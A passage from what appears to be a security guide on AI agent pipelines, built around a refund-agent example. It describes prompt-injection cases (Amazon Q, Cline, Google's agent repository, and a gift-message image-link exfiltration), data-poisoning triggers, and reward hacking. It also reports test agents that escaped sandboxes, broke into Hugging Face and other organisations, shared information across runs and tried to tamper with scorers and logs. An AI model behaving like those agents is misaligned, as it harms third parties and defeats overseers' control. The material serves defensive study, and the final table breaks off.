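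Aljumaily and colleagues found a similar loss of usefulness in simulation when they added prompt defences and an attack detector to their strictest permission checks. The success rate of single attacks fell from 4 per cent to almost zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 98 to 93 per cent. The additions made no difference against a fully compromised model. They also cite results for CaMeL, a design that enforces permissions outside the model, which solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Whether the added protection is worth the lost tasks depends on how much a security failure costs. A shop that loses £40 at a time might prefer the extra completed tasks, but a bank probably wouldn't.

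Counting the actions the model attempts is also useful, even when the refund service blocks them. Aljumaily and colleagues tested two small open-weight models in 156 attack runs each. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64 and 84 per cent of runs, and the strictest checks let it through in 1.3 and 7.7 per cent. If the refund agent's attempts rise from 2 to 30 per cent after a model upgrade while the payments stay correct, the release meets every condition in the table above. But the shop now depends almost entirely on the refund service to block those attempts, and it should find out why they rose before going ahead.

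### Failures too rare to test for

The shop would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one run in 100,000. Even these runs would miss a model trained to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase, unless a test email happened to contain that phrase. A fixed limit in the refund service protects against such rare or well-hidden failures better than more runs do, and developers can test that limit directly with a simulated model.

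Customers will also write emails that no tester imagined. Anthropic warns that automated tests create false confidence if they don't match real use, and recommends combining them with monitoring, user feedback and regular reading of transcripts. A release that passes the tests should therefore go to a small share of customers first.

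## Securing the build and release pipeline

A test result applies only to the version that the shop tested, so nobody should be able to change the agent between testing and release. The pipeline is the weak point because it holds the credentials for publishing releases. An attacker who obtains them can replace the refund agent instead of having to trick it with an email.

### From proposal to production

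Suppose release 43 switches the refund agent to the provider's newer model, rewords two lines of the prompt to suit it, and raises the approval limit from £100 to £150. A developer puts all three changes in a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the main branch. The pipeline builds every release from that branch.

An attacker with a stolen developer password would skip the pull request and write directly to the main branch. Branch protection prevents this by making the repository's server reject any change that did not come through an approved pull request. The rule has to cover administrators and automated accounts too, since an attacker will look for an exempt account.

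Next, someone other than the author reviews the change. An attacker could get approval for a harmless edit and then add a harmful line, so the server should cancel an approval whenever the content changes. AWS's guidance *Balancing speed and safety* recommends a second approval just before production, after the integration tests. If an agent wrote the code, AWS advises against letting the same agent review it, and prefers a reviewer that uses a different model because two sessions of one model can miss the same problems.

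The build job then runs on a new virtual machine that the pipeline deletes afterwards, so malware from an earlier build can't alter this one. Once the job has fetched the packages in the lock file, it loses network access, so build scripts can't download unreviewed files. A shared cache, which saves time by keeping files from earlier jobs, would undo much of this because an attacker who can write to it can put their own files on the new machine. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises disabling all caching in release jobs, although this slows builds.

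Malicious code may also do nothing harmful until testing is over. The shop makes this harder by building the release once and testing the exact files that customers will use. The program has no setting that shows whether it is in production. Because the test job runs all of the project's code, the shop gives it no publishing credentials.

A separate job signs the files and the release manifest so the server can refuse a version swapped in after the tests. This job never runs the project's code, because that code could copy the signing key.

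Release 43 goes to a small share of customers first. Staff monitor its errors, then either extend the release or roll it back. An attacker might raise the share to 100 per cent or turn off the alerts, so both settings belong in files whose changes are reviewed, and the monitoring runs on a machine that the release job can't change.

### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an outsider got destructive instructions into version 1.84.0 of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. The extension has over 950,000 installations, according to CyberInsider. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions in the configuration of CodeBuild, AWS's build service. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and the pipeline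 automatically included that code in the published release.

A second bulletin from AWS (2025) describes how the attacker could obtain the token. If CodeBuild automatically builds pull requests from strangers, it runs their code on a machine that has the token in memory. That code can search the memory and copy the token. If the token had been read-only, the attacker could not have committed anything.

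Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* gives the dates from public commit records, in UTC:

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | The attacker commits the instructions, and 20 minutes later a change to the packaging script that fetches them during a build |
| 17 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 | A pull request removes the change to the packaging script |
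| 19 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0, about 31 hours after 1.84.0 |
| 23 | The press reports the incident |

The instructions would have directed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error in the attacker's code kept them from taking effect. AWS says the code did not execute successfully, while Wiz's *CodeBreach* says it did run on users' machines. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* reconciles the two accounts by explaining that the code started when a user launched the extension, but the error stopped it from calling the assistant's command-line program. TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security* reports that a person claiming to be the attacker said he had disabled the code on purpose. In either case, the flaw in the attacker's code, rather than any control at Amazon, protected users' files.

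Zenity could not establish how the commit reached the main branch, so it is unclear whether anybody reviewed it before the release. A quick review might have missed the problem, because the commit reused another commit's message and the destructive text was in a separate file that the packaging script downloaded later. Tests missed it because the download happened only in production builds. Amazon told TechTarget that staff found the instructions by inspecting code, but did not explain why this took days. Three people reviewed the pull request that removed the change, which Zenity found was unusual for that repository.

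Matt Moore of Chainguard, which sells supply chain security, told TechTarget that branch protection, enforced signed commits or short-lived credentials might have prevented the attack. A build without network access would also have failed at the download. CyberInsider reported that version 1.84.0 was a signed release, but signing did not help because the signature covered the attacker's code too.

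AWS published its first bulletin about 11 hours after the press report. AWS replaced the token and made it harder for builds to read credentials from memory. It still advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, because a build can reach everything in its environment. Customers can instead use a filter to limit automatic builds to trusted users. After researchers found a related misconfiguration, AWS (2026) reminded customers to check that these filters admit only the users on their list.

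### Cline's issue-sorting agent

The Amazon Q attacker needed a build service to run his code. If a pipeline contains an agent that reads text from strangers, an attacker may only need to write a sentence of instructions. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes how Cline, the company behind a coding agent of the same name, learned this in 2026.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a job in which a Claude agent sorted new GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests from users. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

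The job that ran the agent had no permission to change the code or publish a release, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job. An attacker who controlled the agent could overfill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then store malicious files under the names the release job expected. The release job would load them the next time it ran, and the attacker's code could copy the publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, who discovered the flaw, reports in *Clinejection* that the credentials for nightly test versions could also be used to publish to ordinary users.

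Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no response until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. However, staff deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours.

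The new version secretly installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, but was otherwise unchanged. Rizwan says this posed no security risk. That understates the risk, because OpenClaw can run commands and has had a serious security flaw. Whoever published the new version could also have used the same token to release far more harmful code.

Cline removed the sorting agent and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also dropped permanent npm tokens and now publishes only through a GitHub job that proves its identity for each release. After replacing a credential, staff must test that the old one no longer works. In June, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a default that blocks attacks through the cache by letting jobs that outsiders can start read the main branch's cache but not write to it.

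### One agent giving orders to another

Letting only trusted people start a job can protect it from strangers, but this protection fails if an agent has a trusted person's account. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two such cases, which Lisichkin found for Pillar Security in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python.

In the first case, one agent sorted pull requests from anyone and commented on them. A second agent, with more authority, started only when a trusted contributor addressed it in a comment. The first agent posted through an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so the second agent's trust check accepted its comments. A stranger could therefore plant text in a pull request that led the first agent to call the second and pass on the stranger's instructions.

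The second agent could also run any shell command because the developers had left a setting empty, so it could copy its job's access token. The token didn't give permission to change the code, but anyone holding it could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and submit an approving review in the name of GitHub's automation account. An attacker could use it to fake a record showing that a maintainer had asked for a review and the agent had found no problems.

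Google hardened the repository but paid no reward. Its panel wrote that the attack "still requires a maintainer to take an action to merge" the malicious change, and that the panel does not reward reports that depend on deceiving people. This is a fair objection to calling the flaw a full compromise. But the false record was meant to deceive that same maintainer, so her decision offers less protection than if she could trust what she read.

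Google had added two more agents on the weekend after Lisichkin discovered the first flaw. One analysed new issues, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted contributor gave a command. The first agent's account was again trusted, so a stranger could get that agent to give the command. The second agent could only run commands that began with `git` or `gh`, but `git` can start other programs. The second agent's machine held a long-lived token for the bot's account and a key to Google Cloud.

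Google judged that this second flaw had reduced impact because code goes through another internal import and review before it reaches the codebase. It confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project used only for managing GitHub. Google had removed the affected jobs by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July. It had not yet decided on a reward for this report when Lisichkin published his account in August.

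Lisichkin calls the finding the first real-world exploitation of one agent through another. However, he ran the first attack in his own copy of the setup and agrees that Google's required human reviews and branch protection kept the flaws from compromising the repository. He recommends giving agents their own identities with narrow permissions instead of user accounts. A job that needs a person's permission should also require something an agent can't produce by writing a comment, such as confirmation from a logged-in person.

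### Separating reading from publishing

These cases lead to the design rule that a job reading untrusted text should have no access to secrets and no permission to publish, and that the next job should treat its output as untrusted.

GitHub Security Lab described an older version of this arrangement for code. One job builds a stranger's pull request without access to secrets and saves the result as a file, and a second job uses its own permissions to post a comment. If the first job runs an agent, it needs the same restrictions even when it only reads text.

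GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how the company applies the rule in its product for running agents in pipelines. The agent runs in a container behind a firewall. A separate proxy holds the key the agent needs to call its model and adds it to each request. The agent can read the repository but can only propose changes. After it exits, other programs discard proposals that its developers did not allow, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. Separate jobs with write permission then carry out the remaining proposals.

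A developer can still configure this system dangerously. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish text or merge pull requests automatically. An attacker still can't steal the credentials in these configurations, but he may not need them if the next job merges his change.

Suppose the refund shop wants an agent that turns customer complaints into new test emails. The reading job receives the complaints and access to a model through a proxy, and produces a file with a category, a price and the text of a test email. The next job, which is ordinary code, accepts only one of eight categories, a price in whole pence and up to 2,000 characters of text, and puts the result in a pull request. It never inserts the text into a shell command, and it posts from an account whose comments can't start other jobs.

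The test email remains untrusted no matter how many jobs have processed it, and it may still contain a planted instruction. This is acceptable in a test for the refund agent, but it would be dangerous if the developer who reviews the pull request gave the email to a coding agent that holds her GitHub credentials.

GitHub has made some related mistakes harder to make. In June 2026, it changed its standard download step to block the most common ways of loading a stranger's code into a privileged job (GitHub, 2026). The change does not cover jobs triggered by comments. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* also describes a default policy that will block the event that starts such jobs for strangers' pull requests, in public repositories with no policy of their own. GitHub plans to enforce it from 2 December 2026. Neither default prevents a team from giving secrets to an agent that reads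 issues.

### Releasing version 43 in stages

Release 43 of the refund agent has passed its tests. If the shop receives 1,000 emails a day and sends 5 per cent of customers to the new release, that release handles about 50 emails a day. The server assigns customers by customer number, so that nobody switches releases mid-case. With one refund per email and a £150 approval limit, release 43 can pay out at most about £7,500 a day without human approval, compared with £150,000 if every customer used it.

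Staff check all the answers for four days, or about 200 emails. Release 42 mishandles 2 per cent of emails, so an equally good release would make about four errors. The shop sets two conditions for stopping:

- one payment to the wrong card, or one reply containing another customer's data
- nine errors of any other kind.

An equally good release would reach nine errors about 2 per cent of the time. A release that mishandled 5 per cent of emails would reach nine only 67 per cent of the time, so the shop gives the new release to a quarter of customers for two more days before giving it to everyone. This adds 500 emails. At that stage, a limit of 18 errors would stop the worse release about 94 per cent of the time.

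In this example, the ninth error comes on the third day, after 130 emails. The new model tends to refund a whole order when only one item arrived damaged. The refund service allows these payments because they don't exceed the price of the order. The test set contained very few multi-item orders.

A staged release also runs the production version, so it may expose code that stays inactive during tests, as it did in the Amazon Q case. It won't expose code that activates only after a month or affects only one chosen customer.

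### Rolling back the whole release

The server keeps all the files for release 42 ready and reads one setting that determines which release each group of customers uses. Changing that setting restores the old code, prompt, model identifier, tool descriptions and £100 limit at the same time. Restoring only the old model would leave it with the new prompt and the £150 limit.

Rolling back also has to clear any limit saved through the admin page, which would otherwise override the restored one. Before every release, the pipeline sends the previous model a few requests to confirm that the provider still offers it. An attacker could use rollback to bring back a version with a known flaw, so the server should accept only signed releases that the team still lists as safe.

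Rollback doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken. Six customers received £270 too much in total, and three received emails refusing fair claims. The logs contain the release number for every action, so staff can find all nine cases. The shop could ask for the £270 back, but decides to bear the loss. It pays the three refused claims and sends corrections, because it can't withdraw the first emails. If a reply had revealed someone's address, a correction couldn't have undone the disclosure.

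Release 43 also wrote notes to memory, and release 42 will read them. A note such as "full refund agreed" could cause the same error in a later conversation, so staff delete or correct the notes labelled 43. The shop also cancels the refund tokens for cases still in progress and restarts those cases on release 42. The refund service checks for earlier refunds, which prevents it from paying twice.

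During the first stage, the shop can hold refunds and replies for an hour so that staff can cancel them if an automatic alert stops the release in that time. Errors that staff discover the next morning will already have reached customers.

Software already installed on users' computers is harder to roll back. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 from distribution, but existing installations still contained the attacker's code, so AWS had to ask users to update. Cline's users also had to uninstall OpenClaw, because updating Cline did not remove it.

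## Protecting training and evaluation environments

A rollback restores a release that passed its tests, so it is only as good as those tests and the model that passed them. Someone who can alter the machines used to train or test a model can change the model or the tests without touching the release pipeline.

Suppose the shop now fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 past refund cases. The model first learns to copy staff decisions. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts practice cases, scoring code gives each attempt a number, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The two environments contain these parts:

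| Part | In the shop's case | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 emails with staff decisions | Teach the model to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase |
| Task definitions | Practice cases, each with an email, an order and a goal | Leave a task that only cheating can solve |
| Scoring code | A program that compares refunds with the policy | Reward wrong refunds in training, or pass a faulty model in a test |
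| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights, saved every hour during training | Put a different model into the release |
| Package mirror | An internal copy of the outside packages that jobs install | Run an attacker's code in every job |
| Cluster controller | The program that assigns jobs to machines | Run any code on any machine, and so alter everything above |
| Credentials | Keys for data storage and for the model's API | Give access to systems outside the environment |

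Mistakes in the scoring code can do as much damage as an attack. Suppose the scorer searches the reply for the words "refund issued" instead of checking the payment ledger. A model that writes those words without calling the refund tool gets full marks, and over thousands of attempts it learns to report refunds it never issued. A release test that uses the same scorer won't catch the problem.

Cheating on a training task to earn reward is called reward hacking. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original and copied it, and the reward it received reinforced the behaviour.

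Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can cause such behavior, but not how often they do, because a normal training run contains a much smaller share of them.

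### From the data to the logs

The first control is to check where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) also recommends documenting which data has no known origin. For each case, the shop records the original email, the employee who decided it and the date it entered the dataset. After approving the dataset, the shop stores its hash, and the training job stops if the hash no longer matches.

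Strangers wrote the emails, so even an unaltered dataset may contain planted examples. The shop therefore also looks for odd patterns. Suppose staff approve 60 per cent of claims, but all 40 emails that mention "Dana from head office" are labelled "approve". If the phrase had nothing to do with the decision, the chance of this would be 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million. The pattern is almost certainly not a coincidence, but it could still have an innocent cause, since a phrase like "arrived in pieces" would also be associated with approvals. An employee therefore compares the 40 labels with the payment ledger, which the dataset's editors cannot change.

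Few people should be able to change the scoring code, and the model being tested should not be able to read or change it. In the shop, a developer who trains the model can propose a change to the scorer, but a colleague has to approve it. The scorer runs on a separate machine after each attempt has ended, and the model's container holds neither the scoring code nor the expected answers. Some teams use a second model, called a reward model, to score the first one's output. Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models apart from the other models and the data.

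Task definitions need review as well. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Automated checks alone had not kept flawed tasks out, partly because human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

The training job hashes each checkpoint file as it saves it and sends the hash to a store that the job can add to but not edit. The test results include the hash of the checkpoint they apply to, and the release job accepts only the checkpoint with that hash. Booth and colleagues also suggest requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights.

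Old checkpoints are useful when training itself goes wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Checking file hashes could not have revealed this problem, because the files contained exactly what training had produced.

Training, testing and production should each have their own network, with outgoing connections blocked unless a job needs them. The package mirror is a weak point because every job uses it. Jobs should be able to download approved packages from it but not store anything there, so that one job can't leave files for another. Each job should have its own data store key that expires when the job ends, and should not have any production credentials.

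The mirror, the controller and the other internal services need updates as promptly as a public website does. Teams tend to delay these updates because the services seem inaccessible to attackers.

Finally, a program outside the test machine should record the agent's tool calls and network traffic and save them where the agent has no permission to write. Otherwise the agent could destroy the record, even accidentally by filling the disk.

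### The attacks on Ray clusters

Ordinary infrastructure mistakes can expose all of this at once. Ray is an open-source program, developed mainly by Anyscale, that spreads machine-learning jobs across many machines. A job can contain any code, and Ray's controller accepted jobs without requiring a password, so anyone who could connect to the controller could run code on the cluster.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting this on internet-exposed clusters since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers gained access to models, datasets and credentials for other services, and used the clusters' processors to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025, Oligo described a successor, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and attack other exposed clusters.

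Security researchers had reported the missing password in 2023, and it was listed in the CVE catalogue as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability. Ray is designed to run submitted code, and its documentation said operators should deploy Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. The catalogue still marks the entry as disputed.

Anyscale's default was a poor one because a single firewall mistake could give an attacker control of the whole cluster, and many operators did not follow the company's setup advice. Anyscale was right that the behaviour was documented, and a cluster set up as it advised would not have relied on a login alone. The dispute also meant that a team could be fully up to date and still exposed, because some scanners skip disputed entries and there was no patch for behaviour that the developer considered correct. The shop can find the problem by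 trying to connect to its controller from a computer outside the network.

Anyscale's position also assumes that everything inside the network is trustworthy. That assumption is hard to justify when the cluster is testing an agent that can execute commands.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they gained access on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

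OpenAI's report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers that process datasets. They obtained administrator-level access to a cluster, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's VPN, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the test's challenges and solutions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that its published packages were clean.

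Agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, including the package service and a cluster. One agent replaced a trusted test image in the package service, which could have let it pass its task without solving it. OpenAI found no evidence that any job had run the replacement and says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Several protections were missing or too weak:

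- Separate test runs shared one credential for the package service and could write to it, so agents that should have worked alone exchanged information there.
- The isolation depended too heavily on that service. Some of its flaws were previously unknown, so prompt patching could not have removed them, and a second, independent barrier was needed.
- At least one machine had an operating-system flaw that was already public.
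- Staff saw warnings but did not stop the tests for good.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents with disallowed internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that the package service was compromised and took it offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the agents reached the internet again. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

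The tasks themselves contributed to the agents' unauthorised exchanges. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in these exchanges. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part, so impossible tasks are probably not the whole explanation. Still, checking that each task has a solution helps with security as well as fair testing.

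Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, which is short for an incident of this size. Greenblatt's summary (2026) reports that the agents developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheated answers and tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed to alter the record of tool calls affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. If so, keeping those logs out of the agents' reach was one protection that worked.

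OpenAI stopped the test, removed the package service from the research environment and shut down the research model. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. The company also extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company designed the monitoring after studying this incident, and the alerts that went off in June and July failed because of decisions people made.

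### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In each test, the prompt told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

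Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a PyPI package that exposed the credentials of a security company's scanner, then used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

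Nobody had properly checked the environment's internet access before the tests or monitored these runs as they happened. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, which supports this criticism.

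In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it because the company did not know that those runs had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

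One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Network logs avoid this problem because a connection to a public address breaches an offline test whatever the model wrote about it.

Anthropic paused its cyber tests and moved high-risk ones to stronger sandboxes. A separate program now checks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must commit to similar rules, including checking the sandbox before every evaluation. Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false.

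### The tested system as an intruder

Security teams have usually protected test environments from outsiders, such as a thief with a stolen password or the publisher of a malicious package. In these incidents, the intruder was a model already running inside the environment. The company had given it a machine, tools, hours of time and, in many cases, a task that rewarded persistence. The model did not need hostile aims to cause an incident. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing any goal except the one in the test.

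A team therefore has to plan as if the agent will misuse everything its test machine can reach. For the shop, this means checking whether one run can write to a place that another run reads, and whether any internal service accepts requests just because they come from inside the network. It also means checking whether the agent can change the firewall rules that confine it or reach the program that would shut it down.

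OpenAI concludes that each barrier should have an independent backup. If a barrier fails in one run out of 100, a developer relying on it alone would expect 100 escapes over 10,000 runs. A second barrier with the same failure rate would reduce this to one, but only if the two fail independently. If both rely on the same package service, a flaw in that service defeats both at once, and the expected number stays close to 100. Agents that keep looking for gaps, or share what they find, make independence harder to achieve.

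As with sandboxes in production, these precautions matter most for agents that can run commands.

### Realistic tests and isolated ones

Isolation can distort an agent's behavior. An agent that normally browses the web or installs packages may do worse in a sealed environment, so a test there can underestimate its abilities. Missing tools can also lead a model to unintended solutions, as OpenAI observed during training. A model that identifies the test environment as fake may also behave differently than it would with real customers.

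Internet access carries risks even when testers grant it intentionally. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which testers had given it access. Clear limits in the prompt help, but OWASP warns in its review of the summer's incidents, summarised by SC Media, that prompts alone cannot reliably contain such agents.

Most tests can use saved copies of websites and simulated services instead of live internet access. These go out of date and are less messy than the real internet, but a planted instruction on a saved page tests the refund agent just as well as one on a live page. If a test needs live access, a proxy can limit it to listed sites while a person or program monitors the run and can stop it.

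Models without their usual safeguards need the strictest isolation. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that restoring the prompt and surrounding software used in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A team that tests the refund agent exactly as customers will use it faces less risk than a laboratory measuring the most a model can do.

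### Steps for a small team

When a team fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider runs the training, so the team has no cluster or checkpoints to protect. The team still controls the data, and it should remove customer details the model does not need, record where each example came from, and keep the hash of the uploaded file with the identifier of the resulting model. Only a few people should be able to start a training job or switch the agent to a new model. Booth and colleagues recommend testing again after every retraining. The test cases should not appear in the training data.

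A team that only evaluates a hosted model can do without virtual-machine clusters and round-the-clock staff. It needs reviewed scoring code, tasks it has confirmed are solvable, and a temporary machine with no production keys. The machine should connect only to the model's API, through a proxy that holds the key, and logs should go to a separate account. If the team rents processors and installs a program such as Ray, it also has to secure that program's controller.

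Before each batch of tests, a short script on the test machine can try to open a public website, contact the real payment company and alter an old log entry. The tests should start only if all three attempts fail. This check would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the network blocked direct connections and the weakness was in a service the agents were allowed to use. A team testing agents that can run commands should therefore also list every service the test machine can reach and remove those the test does not need.

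## Patching vulnerabilities and cleaning up afterwards

Some flaws will reach customers despite careful tests and releases, and an outsider is often the first to notice. Suppose a security researcher reports one to the shop. With a friend's permission, he ordered her a gift and hid an instruction for the agent in the gift message. The shop also lists gifts under the recipient's account so that she can report damage. When she reported damage, the agent's answer contained a link to an image on the researcher's server, and the link included a list of her other purchases. The support dashboard fetches linked images to show staff photos of broken goods, and it sent him the list when it fetched this one.

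The shop now has to reproduce the flaw, find the affected releases, rank the flaw against its other problems, contain it, fix it, test and deploy the fix, clean up, and tell the people concerned.

A developer acknowledges the report the same day and asks for the exact wording of the gift message. She keeps the report away from any agent with tools, because it contains a working prompt injection. She also doesn't assume the report is true. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for high-profile flaws, though when his team at the security company VulnCheck rejects a GitHub repository, it is usually because the repository contains no exploit code.

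In a test copy of the agent, the attack works in 6 of 20 runs. If its true success rate is 30 per cent and the developer had stopped after five runs, there was a 17 per cent chance that all five would fail and she would wrongly close the report. She then uses a simulated model that always outputs the link, and the dashboard fetches the image every time. She can now test this step without depending on the wording an attacker uses to make the real model output the link.

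The release manifests show that gift messages have been part of the model's input since release 39, so that release and every later one have the flaw. For third-party code, she would search the bill of materials, which has to list what each machine actually installed. Zorz describes a pinned MCP server that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. In that time, 23 of its 69 packages changed but the server's own version number did not, so searching for that number would not have shown which libraries ran on a given day.

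### Deciding what to fix first

Most published flaws are never known to be exploited. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) counts 48,244 new CVE entries in 2025. VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). That is about one for every 55 new entries, though some of the 884 had been public for years.

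Four public sources help a team to pick out the dangerous ones:

| Source | What it contributes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVE entry | A common name for the flaw, a description and usually the affected versions | Flaws that nobody has registered; whether the shop uses the faulty function |
| CVSS severity score, from 0 to 10 | How easy the flaw is to exploit and how much harm it can do | Whether anyone is exploiting it; what it does in combination with another flaw |
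| EPSS score, from 0 to 1 | The estimated probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | How much damage they would do to this shop |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list of the US agency CISA | Confirmation that attackers have used the flaw | Attacks that CISA has not yet confirmed |

Qualys, a security company, recommends patching within 24 to 36 hours if CISA lists the flaw or its EPSS score is above 0.5, Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Patches 570 CVEs in Record Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports. The shop also has to ask whether an outsider can reach the flaw in its own system. Suppose three flaws are open at once:

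| Flaw | Severity | Evidence of attacks | Can an outsider reach it? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the library that opens customers' photos | 7.5 | On CISA's list | Yes, by email | First |
| Gift messages | No score | One researcher's demonstration | Yes, by placing an order | Second |
| In a package that only the build machine uses | 9.8 | None; EPSS 0.02 | No | Third |

Sorting by severity would put the last flaw first. It would also leave out the flaw involving gift messages, because flaws in a shop's own software normally have no CVE entry and therefore no EPSS score.

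### Containment and four kinds of fix

Containing a flaw means stopping the harm before a proper fix exists. Within an hour, the shop blocks the dashboard from loading images from outside addresses, but photos that customers attach to their emails still work. The friend's mail program could also load the image from the agent's reply, so the shop switches replies to plain text and removes web addresses that are not on its list.

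Operators who cannot install a patch at once can often block an attack by changing a setting. Bifrost, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, had a flaw that let attackers run commands without logging in (CVE-2026-90898). The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) explains that the attack worked when authentication for the management functions was off. Operators who could not update immediately could have turned authentication on.

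The shop then chooses a permanent fix:

| Kind of fix | For the gift messages | How fast it ships | How to confirm it | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission change | Block the dashboard's outside connections | Minutes to hours | Try the forbidden action, which should fail every time | Work that needs the permission, such as viewing linked photos |
| Code change | Remove unlisted links from the model's output before anyone sees it | Hours to days | Unit tests with a simulated model | Functions that share the code |
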